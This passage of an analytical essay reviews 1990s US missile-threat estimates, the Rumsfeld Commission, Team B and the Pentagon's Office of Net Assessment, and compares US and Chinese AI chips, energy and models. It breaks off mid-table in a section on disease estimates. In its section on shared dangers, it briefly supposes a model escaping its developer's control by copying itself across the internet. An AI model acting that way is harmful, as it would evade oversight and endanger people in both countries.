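The warnings in the missile estimates of the 1990s changed far more than the evidence did, whereas the errors over Iraq came mostly from bad evidence. In 1995 the agencies judged that no new country would be able to threaten the 48 contiguous states with a long-range missile for 15 years. In 1999 they judged that within 15 years the United States would most likely face such a threat from North Korea, and probably from Iran. North Korea had surprised them with a rocket launch between the two estimates, but most of the difference came from changes in the question they were answering.

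The Republicans who won control of Congress in 1994 had promised a national defence against intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which have a range of more than 5,500 kilometres. President Clinton was unwilling to commit to building one, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 with Moscow did not allow it. The sooner a hostile country could have an ICBM, the stronger the case for the defence and against the treaty.

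### The estimate of 1995

Two military organisations asked for NIE 95-19, *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years*. The Ballistic Missile Defense Organization, the Pentagon office developing the defences, asked about the missile threat to the United States. Space Command also asked about cruise missiles and the threat to allies and American forces abroad. According to the CIA's *NIE 95-19* (1996), the public version of a later outside review, the agencies were slow to agree the terms of reference, lost their first drafter, kept changing the title and finished in haste in the autumn of 1995. By then they had narrowed the subject to North America.

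The intelligence agencies' main judgement was that no country "other than the major declared nuclear powers" would develop or acquire a ballistic missile within 15 years that could threaten the contiguous 48 states or Canada. According to *Flawed Intelligence Report No Guide for Missile Threat*, by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that favoured a national missile defence, Clinton and his allies in Congress used this judgement to oppose the Defend America Act, a bill to deploy such a defence as soon as possible. Later, in 1998, the foundation suggested that the administration had framed the criteria to produce a reassuring answer, so that the agencies "simply answered the loaded question".

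The wording mattered a great deal because the drafters asked only about the contiguous states, which left out the most exposed American territory. North Korea was developing a missile called the Taepo Dong 2, and the NIC's chairman had publicly acknowledged that it might reach Alaska and the far western end of the Hawaiian chain.

The drafters also relied on assumptions about foreign help. *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996), a review by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), identified several that the drafters had presented as findings. One was that no country with ICBMs would sell them. The drafters supported this with a single paragraph, in which they cited an export-control arrangement called the Missile Technology Control Regime and said sellers would probably fear that the missiles would be used against them. They gave no evidence on whether members of the regime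 had refrained from selling missile technology.

The auditors compared the estimate with five standards drawn from the writings of senior intelligence officials. The drafters recorded 12 dissents, none in the key judgements, and admitted gaps in their information. But they did not put numbers on their uncertainty, label their critical assumptions or explore less likely futures. The main judgement had no qualifier, which the auditors read as a claim of 100 per cent certainty. Two NIEs from 1993 were each more than three times as long and met more of the standards. One gave a "small but significant chance (10 to 30 percent)" for one of its key judgements. The auditors worked from the texts alone because the director of central intelligence refused them access to the NIC.

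### The Gates panel

Congress ordered a second review, by people outside government. Robert Gates, a former director of central intelligence, led a panel of seven that included Richard Armitage, a former Pentagon official, and Sidney Drell, a physicist. They issued a unanimous report in December 1996.

The panel found no evidence of political influence on the analysts, and it called unsupported accusations of such influence "irresponsible". It criticised the managers for releasing a thin, hurried paper even though they knew that missile defence was bitterly disputed, and it called the result "politically naive". It also said that largely ignoring Alaska and Hawaii was "foolish from every possible perspective".

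Yet the panel thought the case for the main conclusion was stronger than the drafters had made it. China had taken more than 20 years to develop one of its ICBMs, and India more than 15 to develop a satellite launcher. Both had far greater resources than North Korea. A country that bought the parts would still have to make them work together, build a warhead that survived re-entry, and test the missile in flight, where American sensors could see it. The panel could not imagine a government putting a nuclear warhead, perhaps made with most of its bomb material, on an untested rocket.

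The panel was more critical of how the drafters had dismissed some threats. They had dismissed ICBMs as too difficult, so they hardly considered the motives of the countries concerned. They accepted that a ship-launched cruise missile was feasible, but dismissed it because they saw no motive for it. The panel wanted a standing "red team" of inventive engineers to look for routes that analysts had not expected. It also asked the agencies to list the signs of progress they would watch for and the minimum time between each sign and a usable missile. The panel itself forecast that the United States was unlikely to face a home-built ICBM from the developing world before 2010, even allowing for foreign hardware and advice.

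### The Rumsfeld Commission

This answer disappointed supporters of missile defence in Congress, who had already written another commission into the defence authorization act for fiscal 1997. According to Greg Thielmann, in *Rumsfeld Reprise*, the Republican majority broke with the custom of dividing seats in proportion to party strength and named six of the nine members. Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official, was a strong critic of the result. Donald Rumsfeld, who had been defence secretary under President Ford, chaired the commission. The other members included Paul Wolfowitz, James Woolsey, a former director of central intelligence, and Richard Garwin, a physicist who had helped design the hydrogen bomb and had long argued that national missile defences would not work.

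In a television interview, Frontline's *Richard Garwin* (2002), Garwin said he had believed from the start that the commission's creators wanted someone to "endorse the threat against which we can build a missile defense". He joined anyway because he thought the country should have an honest assessment. The commission did not study defences and took no position on them.

The members of the Rumsfeld Commission could see highly restricted intelligence and question analysts throughout the government. They also heard from outside scientists and defence contractors. They worked for six months on three questions, which appear in *Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States*, the public summary of their secret report of July 1998. The first two concerned what was known and what was not. The third was whether a determined country *can* use open markets, black markets and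 spying to get what it needs, and then keep the time between discovery and deployment as short as possible. The commission did not ask how likely any country was to do so.

The method followed from that third question. The commission worked backwards from a first long-range flight and asked what remained to be done, whereas analysts usually projected forward from what they knew of a programme. The commission gave weight to "inputs", such as foreign engineers, purchases and underground construction, which appear years before any test. Members acknowledged that this meant going beyond what the hard evidence clearly supported, but pointed out that assessments confined to known facts had run two to eight years behind the real programmes. For example, the agencies had expected North Korea to test its medium-range No Dong missile repeatedly before deploying it, but North Korea deployed it after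 what seems to have been one successful flight.

All nine members concluded that North Korea or Iran could "inflict major destruction" on American territory about five years after deciding to do so, and Iraq after ten. The United States might not know about the decision for several of those years. If a country bought a complete missile or fired a shorter-range one from a ship, the United States might have almost no warning.

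The Joint Chiefs of Staff were not persuaded. On 24 August 1998 they wrote that they were still confident of getting warning, in a letter that appears in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Controversies*. One week later North Korea tried to put a satellite into orbit with a three-stage rocket, the Taepo Dong 1, but the third stage failed. American analysts had expected a two-stage rocket and learned of the third stage only after the launch.

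The launch supported the commission's views on surprise and on North Korea's ambitions, but it gave little evidence about the five-year timetable. The rocket did not carry a re-entry vehicle, and it was too weak to deliver a nuclear weapon to the United States. The agencies' record was also better than the public reaction suggested. Robert Walpole explained in *Statement for the Record to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee* (1999) that analysts in 1994 had roughly predicted when North Korea would have a rocket of intercontinental range, but had failed to predict what it would look like.

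### From the Commission to the National Missile Defense Act

In January 1999 William Cohen, the defence secretary, announced full funding to develop a national missile defence system that might be ready in 2005, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In March Congress passed the National Missile Defense Act, by 97 votes to 3 in the Senate and 317 to 105 in the House. The act made it policy to deploy an effective national defence against limited attack "as soon as is technologically possible".

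The Arms Control Association's *The National Missile Defense Act of 1999*, also by Thielmann, calls the commission's report the most important substantive cause. Even after its release, Senate Democrats had expected to block an unqualified endorsement of missile defence. After the North Korean launch, most of them would no longer support a veto, and they settled for amendments, one of which made funding subject to the usual yearly votes. The act authorised no programme and provided no money, but supporters cited it for years as proof that Congress had settled the matter. President George W. Bush took the United States out of the ABM Treaty in 2002, and Russia abandoned the START II arms reduction treaty the next day.

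The 1999 NIE came out six months after the vote, so it cannot have influenced the result, but it did affect later planning for deployment. It judged that North Korea might have a long-range missile in as little as five years. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2000), Defence Department officials treated this as a firm deadline and based the timetable for a deployment decision on it.

### "Could" beside "likely"

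By then, Congress had asked for yearly reports on missiles. Walpole, the National Intelligence Officer responsible, produced the 1999 report as an NIE and consulted former members of the Rumsfeld Commission. He told senators that earlier estimates had covered only what countries were likely to do, while the commission had covered only what countries could do. He thought it was time to put both in one document.

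The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999) assessed which countries would threaten the United States with ICBMs by 2015. It rated such a threat as most likely from Russia, China and North Korea, probable from Iran and possible from Iraq. Its introduction noted that some analysts thought the prominence given to what countries "could" develop lent too much credence to developments that might prove implausible. Walpole told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (1999) that this was the view of one agency.

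At the same hearing he explained that "could" appealed to drafters because analysts from different agencies agreed more readily on what a country could do, which depended on factories, past tests and engineering. They disagreed widely on what a government was likely to do, because that depended on politics. Some thought Iran was very likely to test an ICBM before 2015, while others put the chance below even. A process that rewards agreement will therefore tend to favour statements about capability, even though a president deciding what to build also needs statements about likelihood.

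Joseph Cirincione (2000), an arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Senate that three changes of standard explained almost all of the difference from earlier estimates:

- Analysts now reported what a country could do as well as what it was likely to do.
- They counted a threat to any part of the 50 states. The western tip of the Aleutian Islands is some 5,000 kilometres nearer to Asia than Seattle is, so much shorter-range missiles now qualified.
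- They dated the threat from a missile's first flight test instead of its deployment, which brought it forward by about five years.

The fourth change Walpole listed was that the new estimate ran to 2015 instead of 2010, which gave every programme five more years to succeed.

Two of these changes were easy to defend. Alaska and Hawaii belonged in the estimate because their residents are Americans, and the Gates panel had already criticised their omission. Counting a missile from its first test made sense because a government might well use one tested missile to make threats before formally deploying it. But a reader who compared the two headlines would think the missiles had improved much more than they had. The Gates panel had asked the agencies to state at the outset what had changed since the last estimate and why. Walpole explained his changes of method but did not show how much each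 one had contributed to the new warning.

Cirincione also objected that the drafters had projected missile programmes "independent of significant political and economic changes". Eight days after the paper's release, Washington announced that it would ease sanctions on North Korea in return for a halt to long-range tests. The drafters had not discussed those negotiations, although the outline was known. Analysts had treated politics differently in 1995, when they wrote that India, Israel and Japan could build ICBMs within as few as five years but were unlikely to. In one sentence, they had covered both what the countries could do and what they were likely to do, and given a reason for the difference.

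### How the forecasts turned out

The 1995 judgement was correct. The 15 years it covered ended in November 2010, and by then no hostile country had tested a missile that could reach the contiguous states. The Gates panel's forecast was correct too.

The commission's forecast is harder to score, because its five years began when a country decided to build an ICBM, and that decision might be secret. In 2003 Thielmann pointed out that none of the three countries had flown a missile with even half the range of an ICBM. The forecast could still be right if none of them had yet decided to build one. But the commission had also written that North Korea and Iran were "even now pursuing" the means to threaten American territory, which led many readers to think that the five years had already begun. If so, the forecast for North Korea was about 14 years too early.

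The 1999 drafters made claims that are easier to check:

| Country | What it "could" do | What analysts thought likely | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Convert the Taepo Dong 1 into an ICBM with a light payload | Test the Taepo Dong 2 in 1999 unless politics delayed it, and have an ICBM by 2015 | The Taepo Dong 2 first flew in July 2006 and failed within a minute. The first ICBM test came in July 2017 |
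| Iran | Test an ICBM with a light payload within a few years | Test a satellite launcher by 2010 and "probably" pose an ICBM threat by 2015 | It launched a satellite in 2009 but had no known ICBM test by late 2026 |
| Iraq | Test an ICBM with a light payload within a few years, if it started at once | "Possibly" pose an ICBM threat by 2015 | It never tested one |

North Korea tested its Hwasong-14 missile twice in July 2017 and the larger Hwasong-15 in November. The Hwasong-15's flight path implied enough range to reach any part of the United States, at least with a light payload. These missiles owed little to the Taepo Dong series that had worried analysts in the 1990s, and they arrived quickly. The New York Times reported in January 2018 that intelligence agencies had told the incoming Trump administration a year earlier to expect about four more years before North Korea could hit an American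 city with a nuclear warhead. The commission had expected the threat far too early, but it was right that a poor country could skip the long test programmes of the Cold War and that there might be little warning.

Iran has moved more slowly. In 2026 members of its parliament were still asking the country's leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, to order the development of an ICBM, which implies he had not done so. The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian officials demand Khamenei order ICBM development* also cites a Wall Street Journal report that in March Iran fired two missiles towards the military base on Diego Garcia, about 4,000 kilometres away. That is about three times the range of the Shahab-3 it tested in 1998, but less than the range of an ICBM. The Jerusalem Post's later *Russian engineers helping Iran develop ICBMs to target US, report claims* describes engineers from Russia's space agency helping Iran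 to develop launchers. If so, the commission's emphasis on foreign help still looks sensible. American agencies are unsure even how many missiles Iran already has. In November 2026 they estimated between 1,500 and 2,500, with low confidence, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026).

Forecasts of what was "likely" proved more accurate than forecasts of what "could" happen, but they didn't tell readers how they might fail or how much notice there would be if they did. The "could" forecasts supplied that information, which is useful for decisions with long lead times. A missile defence takes many years to build, and the interceptors that Bush began deploying in 2004 were in place when North Korea had an ICBM in 2017. But without probabilities, "could" forecasts don't help readers choose between dangers, and they are almost impossible to disprove. The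 United States spent heavily and gave up a treaty to meet a threat that was more than a decade further off than many in Congress believed. The commission's members and the agencies had also warned that an enemy could strike sooner by firing a short-range missile from a ship, and the national system offered no protection against that.

### Team A and Team B

Critics had used a rival panel against the agencies once before. In the 1960s NIEs had repeatedly underestimated how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would build, and by the mid-1970s the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, suspected the estimates were understating the Soviet threat again. George H. W. Bush, then director of central intelligence, agreed to an experiment in 1976. The government's own analysts, Team A, would write the yearly estimate of Soviet strategic forces. Outsiders with access to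 the same classified intelligence, Team B, would write their own papers on three subjects: the accuracy of Soviet missiles, Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, and Soviet strategic aims.

The first two panels dealt with technical questions and caused much less controversy than the panel on Soviet aims, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. Its report said openly that the organisers had picked members known to take a darker view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The panel concluded that analysts had counted weapons carefully but had assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war much as Americans did. It believed Moscow was seeking superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

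No evidence could have disproved some of the panel's reasoning. The panel found no sign that the Soviet navy had a new way of detecting submarines without sound, and suggested that one might therefore already be in service undetected. Analysts treated the Iraqi tubes in much the same way in 2002. The panel's numerical estimates were also too high. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the real number.

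The official estimate that winter took a bleaker view of Soviet aims than earlier ones, and news of the exercise reached the press within weeks. In 1978 the Senate's intelligence committee concluded that the panel on Soviet aims had represented only one part of the range of expert opinion. A CIA review in 1989 found that the agencies themselves had overestimated how fast the Soviet Union modernised its missiles and bombers after 1974. Team B had therefore pushed estimates of Soviet forces in the wrong direction. Pipes continued to defend its work on intentions. His complaint that analysts had projected American ideas onto Soviet generals was reasonable, but it did not show that the darkest reading of those generals was correct.

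### When a rival panel helps

The choice of members influences a review's outcome but does not determine it. Jasper Welch, an Air Force general, advised Team B and later sat on the Gates panel, which upheld the agencies' forecast. Wolfowitz also advised Team B before he joined the Rumsfeld Commission. Unlike Team B, the Gates panel included people with varied views and examined the same question that the analysts had answered. This allowed it to test the analysts' reasoning against the time that China and India had taken to build rockets. The panel found faults in the analysts' work but told the politicians who had demanded the review that the main judgement was sound.

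The Team B that assessed Soviet aims had none of these safeguards. Its members agreed with each other before they started, and because they were arguing about intentions, they could make almost any evidence fit their view.

The Rumsfeld Commission falls between the two. Garwin's signature is good evidence that its members did not simply write down a shared opinion, and their analysis of foreign help and short test programmes improved on the agencies' work. But they did not show that the 1995 forecast was wrong, because a country may be able to build a missile within five years and still be unlikely to build one within fifteen. Congress and the press nevertheless treated the commission's report as a refutation of the forecast.

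A rival panel on AI or any other new technology could avoid that confusion by giving its own probability for the judgement under review before adding other questions. Garwin, who came to a similar view, told Frontline that if he had been in charge, he would probably have changed the terms of reference from what was possible to what was likely.

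## Net assessment at the Pentagon

A net assessment compares foreign forces with American ones. The missile estimates of the 1990s and the panels that reviewed them concentrated on foreign weapons and hardly covered American forces. The Pentagon set up an Office of Net Assessment in 1973 to write such comparisons for the secretary of defense, and Andrew Marshall ran it for the next 41 years. He was an economist from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force.

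### Marshall's definition

Marshall developed the approach before he headed the office. In RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (1972), the German version of a report he wrote that April, he argued that the United States was in a long arms race with the Soviet Union and should analyse the contest, decide on its aims and learn to compete well. He thought that military organisations mostly followed their own habits, budgets and memories of past wars, whereas many analysts assumed that each side bought weapons in direct response to the other's latest purchases. If Marshall was right, an outsider who studied those habits could predict some of a rival's choices many years ahead.

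In a memorandum that August, Marshall defined net assessment as "a careful comparison of U.S. weapon systems, forces, and policies" with those of other countries (quoted in the LessWrong essay *Surviving and Shaping Long-Term Competitions*). The comparison would cover doctrine, training, logistics and how each country designed and bought its equipment. He meant it to be diagnostic, showing where each side was efficient or wasteful and leaving the secretary to decide which forces to buy.

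| | National Intelligence Estimate | Net assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Foreign developments | Both sides, and how each responds to the other |
| Horizon | Usually a few years, sometimes 15 or more | Often 20 to 30 years |
| Main content | Judgements about what is true or likely | Trends, and lasting differences between the two sides |
| Writers | Analysts from many agencies, who agree the text | A small office and its contractors |
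| Main readers | The president, senior officials and Congress | The secretary of defense |
| Policy advice | None, by custom | None on force levels, but it points out where the United States has an advantage |

Marshall cared most about the lasting differences, or asymmetries, which a strategist can plan around. A lead in one type of tank may disappear in five years, but a country with long land borders will worry about invasion for centuries.

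Because Marshall's staff worked without the other agencies, they did not have to bargain over wording and could reach conclusions that a service or an agency would have fought. But no agency could record a dissent, so a mistaken assessment might reach the secretary unchallenged.

The Nixon administration first planned a broader programme of national net assessments. In March 1973 the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 178* (1973) told the State Department, the Pentagon and the director of central intelligence to design it. On the same day, Marshall (1973) warned in *Program for National Net Assessment* that letting the departments negotiate a fixed list of topics would limit the choices of Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 224* then created a standing committee of the three organisations,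 chaired by a member of the council's staff.

Marshall moved to the Pentagon that autumn, and the programme went with him. This mattered little for assessing the Cold War, because most of the relevant facts were military. An assessment of AI would depend much more on facts about companies, electricity and trade, which the Pentagon does not control.

### Why intelligence agencies leave out the American side

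Officials noticed in the early 1950s that an estimate of Soviet power was incomplete unless it accounted for American defences. An analyst cannot say how much damage Soviet bombers would do without knowing how many of them American fighters would shoot down. The military services regarded that calculation as a commander's job and did not want the CIA to make it. President Eisenhower assigned it to a separate body under the National Security Council, the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, which estimated the results of a nuclear war until President Johnson's administration abolished it in 1965.

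The custom has survived partly because the law assigns the agencies foreign intelligence, and partly for the same reasons that keep policy advice out of NIEs. If analysts judged that an American weapon would fail, they would be taking a side in a budget dispute, and the losers would have reason to distrust their next report on a foreign army. Marshall's office avoided this problem because it worked for the secretary of defense, who already had to settle such disputes.

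### How much the Soviet Union spent on defence

In September 1973 the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 186* (1973) ordered the first national net assessment, a comparison of what it cost the United States and the Soviet Union to produce, maintain and operate similar forces. The Soviet Union's published defence budget figure was far too low to use for this comparison.

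CIA analysts counted Soviet tanks, ships, missiles and soldiers, worked out what each would cost, and added up the total in roubles. They divided the total by the size of the economy to get the defence burden, the share of national output that went to the military. In the early 1970s they put it at 6 to 8 per cent. In 1976 new evidence about Soviet prices led them to raise the estimate to 11 to 13 per cent.

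The new figure was mainly evidence of inefficiency in Soviet factories, which used about twice as many resources as the analysts had assumed to make already known weapons. The analysts had found few new weapons, but some American politicians took the figure as a sign of a larger military build-up.

Marshall had argued before the revision that the burden was probably between 10 and 20 per cent, and he thought the new figure was still too low. He objected that the CIA left out costs that the Soviet Union bore for military reasons but did not record as defence, such as reserve factory capacity, stockpiles and aid to allies. He also believed the CIA overestimated the size of the Soviet economy.

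The two errors compound. Suppose analysts estimate military spending at 12 units in an economy of 100, a burden of 12 per cent. If the full military cost is actually 18 and the economy is only 75, the burden is 24 per cent. By the 1980s the CIA's figure had risen to 15 to 17 per cent, while people who worked with Marshall put the full burden well above 20 per cent and perhaps above 30.

The difference mattered for strategy because it affected how long Moscow could sustain its military spending. A government can spend 6 per cent of output on its forces indefinitely, so its rival should look for a compromise or prepare to match it. A government that spends a quarter of output is depriving the rest of its economy, so its rival can gain by choosing contests that are expensive for the other side.

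Air defence was Marshall's favourite example. He and Joseph Loftus, a colleague at RAND, believed that the German invasion of 1941 had left Soviet planners inclined to spend heavily on it, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024). By keeping bombers in service, the United States gave them a reason to go on buying radars, fighters and missiles along an enormous border. None of these could attack American territory. In *Pentagon’s Endangered Brain Trust*, Andrew Krepinevich treats the Soviet air defences as a costly failure and as a success for the office, but he worked for Marshall and is not a neutral judge. If fear of invasion drove the spending, Soviet planners might also have bought much of the equipment without any encouragement from American bombers, which weakens his argument.

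Nobody has settled whether Marshall or the CIA was right about the burden of Soviet military spending. In 1990 Mikhail Gorbachev said that the military took 18 per cent of national income. The Soviet definition of national income left out many services, so the same spending would be a smaller share of output by the CIA's measure. That would put his figure close to the CIA's and below Marshall's, although Soviet prices were so artificial that Gorbachev may not have known the full cost. But Marshall was right about the direction of the CIA's error in the early 1970s, and he asked about the cost to the rival when most official comparisons counted weapons.

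### The 1992 assessment of a military revolution

Krepinevich wrote the office's best-known study of a new technology, *The Military-Technical Revolution*, in 1992. He argued that the United States had barely begun to master a new kind of war. Many officers had concluded that it already had, because in the 1991 Gulf War American aircraft destroyed Iraqi targets with guided bombs while suffering very few losses.

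Krepinevich built on the work of Soviet writers. From the late 1970s, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov and others had predicted that sensors, computers and accurate long-range missiles would together become nearly as destructive to an army as small nuclear weapons. Krepinevich accepted this, but thought a military revolution also needed new ways of fighting and new kinds of unit. Britain, France and Germany all had tanks, aircraft and radios in the 1930s, and Germany won in 1940 largely because it had organised them better. He therefore thought the Gulf War might resemble the battle of Cambrai in 1917, which demonstrated the power of massed tanks long before armies knew how to use them.

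CSBA, a Washington think tank that Krepinevich later led, published an edition of the study in 2002 with a foreword by Marshall. He warned that the study was not typical, because it used hardly any classified information and was largely speculation. He wanted the Pentagon to ask how it could recognise useful innovations, protect the careers of inventive officers and buy small numbers of new weapons for experimental units.

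The idea spread quickly as the "revolution in military affairs", a name Marshall preferred because it emphasised technology less. It shaped the Joint Chiefs' plans in the later 1990s. In 2001 Donald Rumsfeld, defence secretary for the second time, asked Marshall to lead a strategy review, and "transformation" became Rumsfeld's slogan. Chinese officers studied the idea too. General Chen Zhou told The Economist in 2012 that he and his colleagues had translated everything Marshall wrote.

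The study forecast the main trend well. Guided weapons made up about 8 per cent of the bombs and missiles that American aircraft used in 1991 and about 68 per cent in the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Krepinevich also expected rivals to acquire accurate missiles and threaten the ports, airfields and large ships that American forces depended on. China had an anti-ship ballistic missile by about 2010.

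The people who acted on the idea did less well. The Army spent about $18 billion on Future Combat Systems, a family of networked vehicles, before the Pentagon cancelled it in 2009. Networked forces defeated Iraq's army in three weeks but could not end the insurgency that followed. In Ukraine, both armies have drones and guided weapons, which have mostly made it harder to advance.

Krepinevich gave few dates and no probabilities, so nobody can score the study as strictly as the missile estimates. Its most useful claim was that knowing how to use a technology is a separate advantage from owning it, and can take decades to acquire.

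### Criticisms of the office

Outsiders could rarely check the office's work. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), a New York Times report, describes the office as "often secretive and sometimes opaque". Secrecy had a purpose, because an honest comparison reveals American weaknesses, which officials are more likely to admit in a paper with very few readers. But it also protected poor work from outside criticism. A declassified memorandum (Department of Defense, 1974) criticises an early naval net assessment for using measures so crude that a moderately informed reader could partly discredit them.

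The office's effect is equally hard to measure. Its defenders credit it with influencing Soviet spending, the adoption of guided weapons and early attention to China. Each of these had other causes, and secretaries of defense seldom record which papers changed their minds. Michael Desch, a political scientist, argued in 2014 that admirers had exaggerated Marshall's influence and that Marshall had exaggerated foreign threats. Admirers could reply that a unit of about a dozen people needed to improve only one large decision to repay its cost, which is true but would justify almost any small office.

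The office also depended heavily on Marshall. He wrote little, had no fixed method and taught by asking questions. Many of his former staff went on to senior posts and universities, which spread his way of thinking but made it harder to find critics who knew the work well. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025) says that James Baker, who took over in 2015, was expected to address nearer threats as well as distant ones. Fox News (2025) reported that the office had failed to produce classified net assessments for years, and that one of its analysts, Adam Lovinger, had complained about this to the director.

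### The order to close it

On 13 March 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to reassign the office's staff and end its contracts. He also gave his deputy 30 days to plan how to rebuild the office in line with his priorities, Breaking Defense reported. The Pentagon said it needed to concentrate resources on the most pressing challenges and maintain "accountability and efficiency", according to a statement reprinted by Small Wars Journal.

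The office also faced a political grievance because it had paid Stefan Halper, an academic who was an FBI informant during the investigation of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Senator Charles Grassley (2025), a Republican who had questioned those contracts since 2019, wrote to Hegseth about the office's spending and output five weeks before the order. The day after the order, a Pentagon account on X accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax". RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, concluded from this that politics was at least part of the motive. The complaints about output would have justified reform whatever the motive.

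The office's status in late 2026 is unclear. In October 2025 The Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored it with a lower rank and a smaller budget. But a Department of Defense (2026) list of key officials, updated on 24 June, still placed the director's post among those that no longer exist and named nobody after Baker. Both could be correct if the new office ranks too low for its head to appear on the list. Some members of Congress have looked outside the office for this kind of work. The U.S. Congress' *H.R. 5167* (2025), a House bill for the intelligence agencies, has a section headed "Net assessments of the People's Republic of China".

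### A net assessment of the United States and China in AI

Marshall's method suits the AI competition between the United States and China in several respects. The contest has two main rivals with different strengths, and it will last for decades. A net assessor would compare their chips, energy, models and adoption of AI, and then ask which differences will persist.

The American lead is largest in chips. In November 2026 one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, had computing power equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of data centres. A companion analysis that month, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, put this at about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

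The gap in production is wider still. Epoch AI compared how much high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, Huawei and Nvidia can each use. Nvidia has 73 times as much in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia an advantage of roughly 200 to 1 in total computing power. By 2028, Epoch expects the memory gap to fall to 11 to 1 and the gap per gigabyte to grow to 9 to 1, which would make the combined advantage about 100 to 1. China is also held back by the software that runs on its chips, which Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes as unstable and poorly documented.

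The chip lead depends partly on American policy, which an NIE would treat as background. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. A net assessment would have to examine both that policy and China's response to it. Export controls deny Chinese companies the best chips, but they also give Huawei customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia.

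China's advantage is in energy. It added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with 51 in the United States, according to a letter that OpenAI sent the White House in October 2025. Much of this was solar and wind power, which on average produce well below full capacity, but the difference is still large. Colossus 2, which had an estimated 946 megawatts in September 2026, gets about two and a half times as much computing power from each megawatt as Horinger, which uses 170 megawatts. China can tolerate that inefficiency more easily than the United States could. Epoch expects Horinger's power supply to double by early 2028 while its computing power grows by only about three-quarters, which also suggests that chips are a tighter constraint there than power.

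The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in chips. The anonymous website *US vs China* cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which put the difference between the two countries' top models at 2.7 percentage points, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 in early 2023. One explanation is that Chinese developers use their chips well, rent American chips abroad and learn from published American work. Another is that public rankings miss much of the American lead, because they leave out unreleased models and how many copies each country can run at once. If the first explanation is right, export controls delay China less than their supporters hope.

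Adoption is the hardest to compare because estimates of AI use in China differ widely. Microsoft estimated that about 28 per cent of working-age Americans and 16 per cent of working-age Chinese people used AI in the second half of 2025. But China's official internet survey counted 515 million users of generative AI by June 2025, more than a third of the population. The comparison is clearer in factories, where China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024 and the United States installed about 34,000.

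None of these figures shows which armed forces use AI better. Andrew May, then the office's deputy director, argued in a book that doctrine, training and skill have mattered at least as much as the technical qualities of weapons. A comparison based on chips and test scores would miss these factors, just as counts of tanks would have misled an observer in 1940.

On this evidence, the United States has a large lead in chips that should last until at least 2028, and China has a lasting advantage in electricity and manufacturing. The American lead in models is small and could change within months. The figures are uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a newsletter's attempt to count China's chips from outside, expresses the hope that the government secretly keeps a better estimate. The intelligence agencies could improve such a comparison most by finding smuggled chips, rented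 computing power and military projects.

### Dangers that both sides share

Marshall's comparisons assumed that one side's weakness was the other's opportunity, which is often false for AI. If a Chinese or American developer lost control of a model that could copy itself across the internet, people in both countries would be in danger. A table of relative strengths would wrongly show poor safety testing in China as an American advantage.

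A comparison of two countries could miss a growing danger to both. Suppose each country has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster that harms both. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 4 per cent. Now suppose each country hurries because it fears the other, doubling its chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster rises to nearly 8 per cent, even though neither country has gained on the other.

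The balance still affects this danger. A country two years ahead could spend one of those years on testing, whereas a country two months ahead probably would not. But a lead makes people safer only if the leader uses it for work such as testing, and measuring the lead cannot show whether it will. An assessor would have to study how developers on both sides make decisions under pressure. Marshall's interest in the habits of organisations would help here.

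The number of actors is another difficulty. Private companies develop the leading American models, and they compete with one another as well as with China. Criminal groups can use any published model, whichever country it comes from. Marshall could treat the American side as one competitor when he studied armies, but doing so with AI would hide some of the pressures that make an accident more likely.

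Cold War officials sometimes saw a rival's weakness as a danger to themselves. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with electronic locks that prevented unauthorised use. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described the locks publicly in 1962, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. Better control of its weapons would have made the Soviet Union a more capable nuclear power and Americans safer.

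## Estimates on disease and climate change

Epidemics and droughts are dangers that no enemy has planned, and most of the science about them is public. Intelligence analysts who assess them have to rely on the work of outside scientists, as the drafters of an AI estimate would.

### The disease estimate of January 2000

In June 1996 President Clinton called for a more focused American policy on infectious disease. As part of that effort, *The Global Infectious Disease Threat and Its Implications for the United States* (Noah and Fidas 2000), an unclassified NIE, forecast the course of such diseases over the next 20 years. Don Noah worked at the Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center and George Fidas at the NIC. They had epidemiologists outside the government review their text, unlike the drafters of the Iraq estimate two years later.

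They judged that new and returning diseases would be a growing threat to health and would complicate American security throughout the period. They also compared three scenarios:

| Scenario | What would happen by 2020 | The drafters' view |
|---|---|---|
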